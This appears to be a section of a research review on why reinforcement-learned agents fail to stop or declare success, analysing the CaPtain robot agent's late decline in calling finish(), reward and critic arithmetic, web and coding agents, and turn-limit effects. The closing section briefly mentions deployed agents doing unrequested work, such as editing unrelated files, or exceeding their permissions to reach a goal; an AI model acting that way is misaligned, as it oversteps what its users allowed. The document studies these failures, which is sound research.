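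### The fall after round 340

The researchers continued training beyond round 300 and tested each saved version on 80 episodes. After about round 340, the share of episodes that ended in a successful final state held at about 65%, while the share that also called `finish()` fell from about 60% to 44%. The share of solved episodes that ended without a `finish()` call therefore rose from roughly 8% to 32%.

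In the lost episodes, the agent kept measuring, photographing and comparing a solved scene until it ran out of requests. False finishes stayed rare. The tests did not use the 15-request cut-off from training, so the agent usually had more chances to finish than in training, but it still didn't take them.

Each version's score comes from 80 episodes and has a standard error of about 5.5 points. A single low score would be weak evidence of a decline, but *CaPtain* shows the decline in a moving average over five versions. The researchers chose round 300 because of this decline, so the 67.5% describes the agent before its stopping behaviour deteriorated. It doesn't show how the agent would behave after longer training with this reward.

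Imitation had taught the agent to declare its work finished, and before reinforcement learning it did so in 94% of the test episodes it solved. Reinforcement learning made it do so less often, even though the agent was directly rewarded for this. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the drop.

### Three explanations for the late fall

The researchers give three reasons why the returns allowed this drift: a missed finish still earns 0.25, the penalty for work after success is capped, and the critic values every solved state at close to 1. The arithmetic supports some of these reasons more strongly than others.

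The 0.25 for a missed finish makes little difference to an agent choosing whether to call `finish()`, because the agent loses 0.75 by not calling it. The 0.25 matters more when the trainer compares runs. *CaPtain* samples four runs from each starting position, and one part of a run's advantage is its total reward minus the group's average.

Suppose one run solves the task, makes 15 more measurements and never finishes, for a total of 0.175, while the other three use up their budgets and receive −0.1 each. The group's average is about −0.03, so this part of the advantage is +0.21 for every request in the solved run, including the unnecessary measurements. If one of the other three had solved the task and finished, the average would be 0.24 and this part of the advantage would be −0.07. The partial credit can therefore reinforce missed finishes on tasks the agent rarely solves, but usually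 not on easier ones.

**The cap of 0.45** is a weaker explanation. An agent that only takes measurements is charged 0.005 per request, so it would need 90 requests to reach the cap, but an episode allows only 60. The 15-request cut-off usually stops such an agent after a charge of 0.075. It would also have to make about 47 physical actions to reach the cap within those 15 requests. Removing the cap would therefore hardly affect an agent that keeps measuring a solved scene, but raising the charge per request would affect it.

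The critic predicts whether the goal will be met at the end of the episode, whether or not the agent declares success. It receives 36 facts about the scene that the agent never receives, such as the distance between an object and its destination. This makes it good at recognising useful movements. In offline runs by an earlier 9-billion-parameter model, a successful grasp raised the predicted chance of success by a median of 5.8 points, while requests that only took measurements barely changed it.

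In a solved scene, however, the critic has the weakness described earlier for critics that predict success. A correct `finish()` gets a credit of about 0, and another measurement gets −0.005. When the environment cuts off the episode, the last request does get a large penalty, 0.25 − 1 − 0.005 = −0.755. But the trainer passes 90% of each request's credit back to the request before it, so the first of 15 unnecessary requests receives 23% of that penalty, or about −0.17. Most of the penalty falls on the last few requests, long after the agent could have finished.

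These are the credits before the trainer subtracts the run's average and adds the comparison with the other runs. They support the researchers' view that the critic helps little with the decision to stop. But the return is still about 0.8 lower for a missed finish than for a prompt one, so the fall went against the reward's ranking of outcomes. A small penalty explains why the agent might check two or three times too often, but not why it would fail to finish at all.

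### Noise and other possible causes

Noise in training could have let the habit drift. The researchers estimated that, for an early version of the agent, an update would need about 9,500 episodes for the useful signal to match the noise, but each update used 1,024.

To save computation, the trainer also used at most eight requests from each episode to update the policy. In a 32-request run, the one request that contains `finish()` has a 25% chance of being included. The trainer gives the sampled requests more weight to compensate, which keeps the update correct on average but makes it noisier. Noise alone should not push the habit steadily in one direction, so it is at most part of the explanation.

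The environment could have encouraged more checking. When an agent calls `finish()`, software reviews the agent's recorded measurements and can refuse the call twice before accepting the third. An agent may therefore learn to collect more measurements than it needs before its first call.

The other feature is an error in one of the 40 tasks. The task's success check is off by 3.5 millimetres and rejects correct placements, so every version of the agent scored zero on it. If training used the same check, an agent that placed the object correctly and called `finish()` received −0.3, while one that kept measuring until its budget ran out received −0.1. On that task, the reward would have trained the agent not to call `finish()`. The researchers didn't test whether either feature contributed to the late fall, so any link is conjecture.

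### A separate target for finishing

The researchers suggest using a separate training target for the decision to finish, such as whether the agent both succeeded and declared success. A critic trained on that target would no longer assign a value of 1 to every solved scene.

Late in training, the agent eventually declared 68% of its solved scenes finished. At that rate, the new critic would value a solved scene at about 0.68, so calling `finish()` would get a credit of 1 − 0.68 = +0.32. At a rate of 94%, the credit would be only +0.06. The incentive to call `finish()` would therefore grow as the agent declared fewer of its solved scenes finished, which the existing critic cannot provide.

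The remedy might still leave delay almost unpenalised. To avoid penalising measurements for the passage of time, *CaPtain* has the critic value the scene before and after each request as though both belonged to the same point in the episode. The critic then doesn't penalise a measurement that leaves the scene unchanged, even though it brings the agent closer to its limit. The new target would reward finishing, but the small penalty already in place would remain the main one for delay. The researchers haven't tested the idea.

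A tight limit on further work can also contain the problem. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a model to inspect an image it has generated and then either edit it or declare it done. Their reward deducts 0.5 for declaring a faulty image done, but nothing for an unnecessary edit that leaves the image's score unchanged. On its own, this would encourage the model to keep editing when it is uncertain. But an episode allows at most three edits, so the model can waste far less work than a robot agent with 60 requests.

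### What the comparison between runs can establish

The evidence for the charge is a comparison between an earlier run without it and a later run with it. *CaPtain* doesn't report two runs that differ only in the charge, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. Its appendices also contain no test that varies the 0.25, the cap or the penalty for a false finish. The paper documents the late fall only once, in the main run, although the researchers say they saw the same failure in an earlier run.

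All the reinforcement learning took place in one simulator, and the agent was trained from one small model. A larger model might detect more accurately when a scene is solved and so need fewer further checks, but the effect of model size on this failure is untested.

The charge also requires an environment that can detect success before the agent declares it. The simulator can do this easily because it tracks the position of every object. A coding environment could run its hidden tests after each change to the repository, much as Cim and colleagues did after their runs ended, but this would add to the cost of training. For a research report or an open-ended design task, there may be no reliable test of an unfinished result, so the trainer would not know when to start charging.

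## Do stopping habits carry over to new tasks, budgets and real use?

An agent that stops at the right time in training may have learned to recognise a finished task, or it may only have learned that episodes usually end after about six steps. If all the training tasks have a similar length, both habits receive the same reward, but they lead to different behaviour on a longer task, under a different turn limit or in an unfamiliar environment.

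### A web agent trained on short episodes

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, also the starting model for *CaPtain*, to operate websites. Most of their training examples covered one basic action, such as setting a price filter, and some combined two. Each ended with a `done` action. The 4,614 examples contain 27,646 steps, an average of six each.

The agent's success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3% on single-action tasks from websites left out of training. On whole tasks, which usually combine several basic actions, the agent stopped much sooner than before, and its success rate stayed level or fell.

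| Whole tasks | Median steps before training | Median steps after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen sites from the same collection | 18 | 9 | 38.7% | 39.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 40 | 8 | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| WebVoyager | 80 | 9 | 45.5% | 32.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 14 | 17.9% | 8.6% |

The untrained agent was not good at deciding when to stop either. Its median step counts of 40 and 100 were the maximum allowed on those benchmarks, and it hit the limit in 56% of WebArena-Lite episodes.

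Pham-Dinh and colleagues then removed the final `done` step from every example and trained the model on the remaining steps. The new agent ran to its 40-step limit in 96% of episodes, both on the unseen sites and on WebArena-Lite. On the unseen sites, the success rate was 34.4% without the `done` steps and 39.2% with them. On WebArena-Lite, it was 22.5% without them and 20.3% with them. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

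The agent did no better on whole tasks when it kept going, so stopping early was probably not the main reason it failed at them. Adding a planner helped much more, raising success to 58.1% on the unseen sites and 36.4% on WebArena-Lite. The planner, an untrained copy of the model, split each task into basic actions and decided when the whole task was complete. It passed the actions to the trained agent one at a time, so the agent was right to stop after each one.

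Never finishing only slightly lowered the agent's success rate on the 41 unseen-site tasks that need no answer. It solved 39.8% of them without the `done` steps and 41.5% with them. On the 21 tasks that end in an answer, it solved 23.8% without those steps and 34.9% with them. A success-only reward based on the first group would give the agent almost no reason to learn to finish.

### A step count or a sense of completion?

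This training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. It raised the probability of each recorded output and used no reward, so the study cannot show how a reward affects stopping. It does show that examples can strongly change an agent's stopping habit. After training on about 23,000 steps with no `done`, the agent reached its limit on WebArena-Lite 96% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained model.

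The trained agent must have responded to something besides the average frequency of `done`. An agent that ignored the page and copied that frequency would choose `done` on one step in six. Its median run would last four steps, and fewer than one run in 1,000 would last 40. The trained agent's medians were 8 to 14 steps, and 17% of its WebVoyager runs reached a 40-step limit.

The agent may have learned to stop when it completes a single basic action, since the researchers report that it stops after one. It would then have learned to recognise a goal, but a smaller one than the user's. A rough sense of how many steps have passed could also produce similar medians. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could train the agent on actions that take three steps on some sites and twelve on others, then check whether it stops when the action is complete or after a typical number of steps.

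Like the shortened web examples, training runs in environments such as ALFWorld contain no done actions. Reinforcement learning there could therefore weaken an agent's existing habit of finishing, but this is an untested conjecture.

Coding agents can also learn a broader habit than their trainers intended. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studies agents fine-tuned to submit when a test passes, based on a rule that labelled when to stop. It first presents the fine-tuned models with the passing tests in recorded runs, where stopping at these points saved 24–25%, compared with 19% for the rule itself. In their own runs, the agents saved 26–33%, but they also submitted more often without any passing test, so they had apparently become readier to submit in general. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper labels its breakdown of these agents a historical diagnostic and did not recompute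 it for the corrected results.

Measurements of termination lag suggest that a model may carry its checking routine from one benchmark to another. In Cim and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, each model's median lag differed by no more than two steps between the Python tasks and the tasks in nine languages, although both models took longer to reach a correct patch on the second set. If lag simply grew with task difficulty, it should have differed more. But the two benchmarks have the same format, so this is carry-over between similar benchmarks.

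### What happens when the turn limit is tighter than in training?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning under several turn limits. They trained directly from the base models, with no imitation stage. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, where a task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

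| Task and full turn limit | Quarter of the limit: before, after training | Full limit: before, after training |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a grid to cross (70) | 34.0%, 31.9% | 58.5%, 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT, programming (10) | 42.8%, 31.5% | 56.8%, 66.5% |
| BFCL, function calls (24) | 4.8%, 3.8% | 37.8%, 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries (10) | 29.8%, 27.0% | 40.8%, 49.4% |

Training helped on every task at the full limit. At a quarter of that limit, it hurt on every task, though not with every algorithm. On FrozenLake, models trained with GiGPO or PPO still did better than the base model at the shorter limit. On DeepCoder-MT, models trained at the full limit did worse than their base models at the shorter one with all three algorithms.

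The programming tasks can still be solved within the short limit, because the agent writes a complete program on each turn and could in principle succeed on the first. It then sees the unit test results and can revise. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly improved this ability to recover from mistakes. When they gave the 4-billion-parameter models identical situations, the trained model's next action was better in only 46.8% of programming states, but in 67.3% after an inserted mistake.

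A generous turn limit can favour an agent that is good at fixing its mistakes over one that makes better first attempts. Suppose one agent's first program is right 40% of the time, and each later turn has a 10% chance of fixing a wrong one. A second agent's first program is right 30% of the time, but each later turn has a 20% chance of fixing a wrong one.

| Turns allowed | Better first attempt | Better recovery |
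|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 44% |
| 10 | 77% | 91% |

A success-only reward under the ten-turn limit favours the second agent, which is the worse one when only two turns are available.

A turn counter was not enough to prepare agents for tighter limits without practice under different limits. Every prompt included the maximum number of turns, the number used and the number left, but in ordinary training the maximum for a task never changed, so the agents had no practice at starting with only a few turns. A method called BudgetMix draws a new limit for each task, from a tenth of the full limit up to all of it. With BudgetMix, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 45.5% of the programming tasks at a quarter of the full limit, instead of 31.5%, and its score at the full limit barely changed (66.8% against 66.5%).

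The study measured success within a limit and did not count work after success. Its results show that an agent's behaviour before it solves a task can depend on the length of its training episodes.

### Finishing in altered scenes and on other robots

*CaPtain* directly compares how a robot agent finishes tasks after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The researchers tested both versions on the original tasks and on sets with changed objects, layouts, lighting and instructions. They report each success rate with and without the requirement to call `finish()`, and the missed finishes below are calculated from the difference.

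| Test set | Missed finishes after imitation | Missed finishes after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (original tasks) | 8 of 133 solved (6.0%) | 15 of 177 (8.5%) |
| LIBERO-PRO, four suites | 33 of 394 (8.4%) | 78 of 549 (14.2%) |
| LIBERO-PRO, four categories | 1 of 78 (1.3%) | 13 of 110 (11.8%) |
| LIBERO-Plus | 28 of 340 (8.2%) | 50 of 463 (10.8%) |
| LIBERO-MAX, static scenes | 5 of 41 (12.2%) | 5 of 56 (8.9%) |
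| LIBERO-MAX, changes during the episode | 0 of 32 (0%) | 9 of 49 (18.4%) |

The rate rose in five of the six rows. These results are for the agent from round 300, the version the researchers chose, so a milder form of the problem was already present before the late fall in finishing.

Part of the rise may come from the agent solving more scenes after reinforcement learning, including harder ones in which success may be more difficult to recognise. The four-suite version of LIBERO-PRO allows a rough check, because one suite consists of long tasks. The share of finishes the agent missed on these tasks hardly changed, from 43% (16 of 37) after imitation to 46% (36 of 78) after reinforcement learning. On the shorter tasks it rose from 4.8% (17 of 357) to 8.9% (42 of 471). The larger share of long tasks among the solved scenes explains about a third of the overall rise on LIBERO-PRO.

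The pattern differs on the original LIBERO tasks, where missed finishes stayed at about 5% outside the long suite but rose from 2 of 15 to 7 of 23 within it. These counts are small, so the comparison supports a modest overall decline in finishing but doesn't firmly establish where it happens.

On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the round-300 agent solved 21.6% of 250 scenes without further training, compared with 16.8% for the imitation-trained version. False finishes fell from 45 to 16. A later version, from round 400, called `finish()` in only 13–15 of 250 episodes, whether or not it had solved the scene. If it solved about as many scenes as the round-300 agent (54), it failed to call `finish()` in at least 39 of them.

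The researchers say that most RoboTwin episodes ended at the request limit, often because the agent was rechecking a solved scene. In one early evaluation, the agent never called `finish()` in 7 of the 11 episodes it solved. But many other episodes were never solved, and in those it is correct not to call `finish()`. Among 437 failures of earlier versions, the first obstacle was coordinating both arms in 167 and a contact or force guard in 149.

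Low confidence is another possible explanation. Under *CaPtain*'s rewards, declaring success has a higher expected reward than running out of budget only if the chance of success is above about 21%. An agent that solved about 22% of unfamiliar scenes, and had no ability to judge them, would gain almost nothing by declaring success. But low confidence cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the late version also stopped declaring success on familiar tasks, where it solved about 65%.

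### Does reinforcement learning erode a habit learned by imitation?

These findings suggest a two-part hypothesis: imitation teaches an agent to stop soon after success, and success-only reinforcement learning then fails to maintain that habit. The mechanism would work as follows:

1. The imitated examples end with a done action, so the agent starts reinforcement learning with a high chance of finishing in solved states.
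2. As calculated earlier, the average update to the choice between finishing and continuing is zero if the result is safe and counts whether or not the agent declares it.
3. Sampling noise can then shift the habit, and so can the reinforcement of further work in unsolved states, if the agent generalises it to solved states that look similar.

*Back to Basics* supports the first part, since removing one step from each example almost eliminated finishing. But the stopping habit it produced by imitation suited whole tasks poorly, so imitation does not guarantee stopping at the right point. The study used no reinforcement learning, so it does not bear on the second part.

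*CaPtain* is relevant to both parts, but its reward was not success-only. The reward favoured declaring success, and a further penalty discouraged large departures from the imitation-trained model's outputs. Finishing still declined, which shows that a habit learned by imitation can erode, but the indifference calculation in step 2 cannot explain this decline. Erosion might be faster under a success-only reward, or the decline might have a cause specific to this training run.

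Results from coding agents are mixed. *SWE-Master*'s agent submitted early after imitation and ran closer to its turn limit during reinforcement learning, which fits the hypothesis. By contrast, the agent in *LEGO-RL* came to end a slightly larger share of its runs with an explicit finish. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues cannot test for erosion, because their models had no imitation stage.

A fair test would put both versions of an agent in the same solved states. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, have developed a method that comes close. They let one checkpoint act up to a chosen point, copy the environment and history, and let another checkpoint continue. This separates two effects that a final score combines:

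final success = chance of reaching the chosen state × chance of completing the task from there

One ALFWorld test used states exactly two actions from success and gave each checkpoint two actions to finish the task. The checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning reached such states about six times as often as the imitation-trained one. It also completed the task more often when both started from identical copies of those states. Reinforcement learning therefore improved both the approach to the goal and the last steps towards it.

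The experiment does not test stopping, because ALFWorld ends the episode when the agent succeeds. In the second benchmark, TravelPlanner, the agent submits its own plan, and the second checkpoint takes over just before the first one's final output. The second checkpoint can make up to four decisions, including more tool calls, but the study scores the resulting plan, not how promptly the agent submits it.

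The same separation can be applied to finishing:

correct finishes = chance of solving the task × chance of declaring a solved task

For *CaPtain*'s original tasks, this gives 0.554 × 0.940 = 52.1% after imitation and 0.738 × 0.915 = 67.5% at round 300. The product rises because solving improves, even though declaring falls slightly.

These figures still compare different solved scenes. Giving both versions the same solved scenes would remove that difference. To test the hypothesis, researchers would also need to train two agents from the same imitation checkpoint, one with a success-only reward and one with a reward that favours prompt finishing. None of the studies discussed here includes that comparison.

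### Work beyond the task in real use

Outside training, an agent may do something its user never requested, such as editing an unrelated file. This is evidence about stopping only if the agent had already met the goal. Before then, it may be persisting, which an outcome reward encourages because further work can still earn the reward. If it exceeds its permissions to reach the goal, the problem is which actions it treats as allowed, and it may still stop as soon as it succeeds.

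The two kinds of extra work can look alike in a log. Cim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which failed coding runs were longer than successful ones and continued after they could no longer recover. They also cite a study in which some successful runs kept exploring after a verified fix. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know when the result first became correct. One way to find out is to save and test intermediate states, as Cim and colleagues did.

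Cim and colleagues also cite a finding that prompts asking for certainty lead coding agents to do more verification, so a user's wording could lengthen a run without any change in the model's training. When *CaPtain* tested its agent on RoboDojo, another two-armed benchmark, it added an instruction about finishing to the task description to encourage the agent to stop. The agent solved only 0.8% of episodes there, too few to show whether the instruction helped.

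They also ran the agent on a physical robot after adapting it in a simulation of that robot. In the two episodes they show, it placed a cube in a tray and worked out which objects an indirect instruction referred to. Two successful episodes are too few to establish how often it would finish a task without declaring it done.

*CaPtain* links over-checking to how its reward treated finishing, but its evidence comes from simulated training. None of the studies here traces the behaviour of a widely deployed agent to how its training rewarded stopping. Doing so would require the reward used in training, a comparable model trained with a different reward, and a record of what the agent did after it succeeded.
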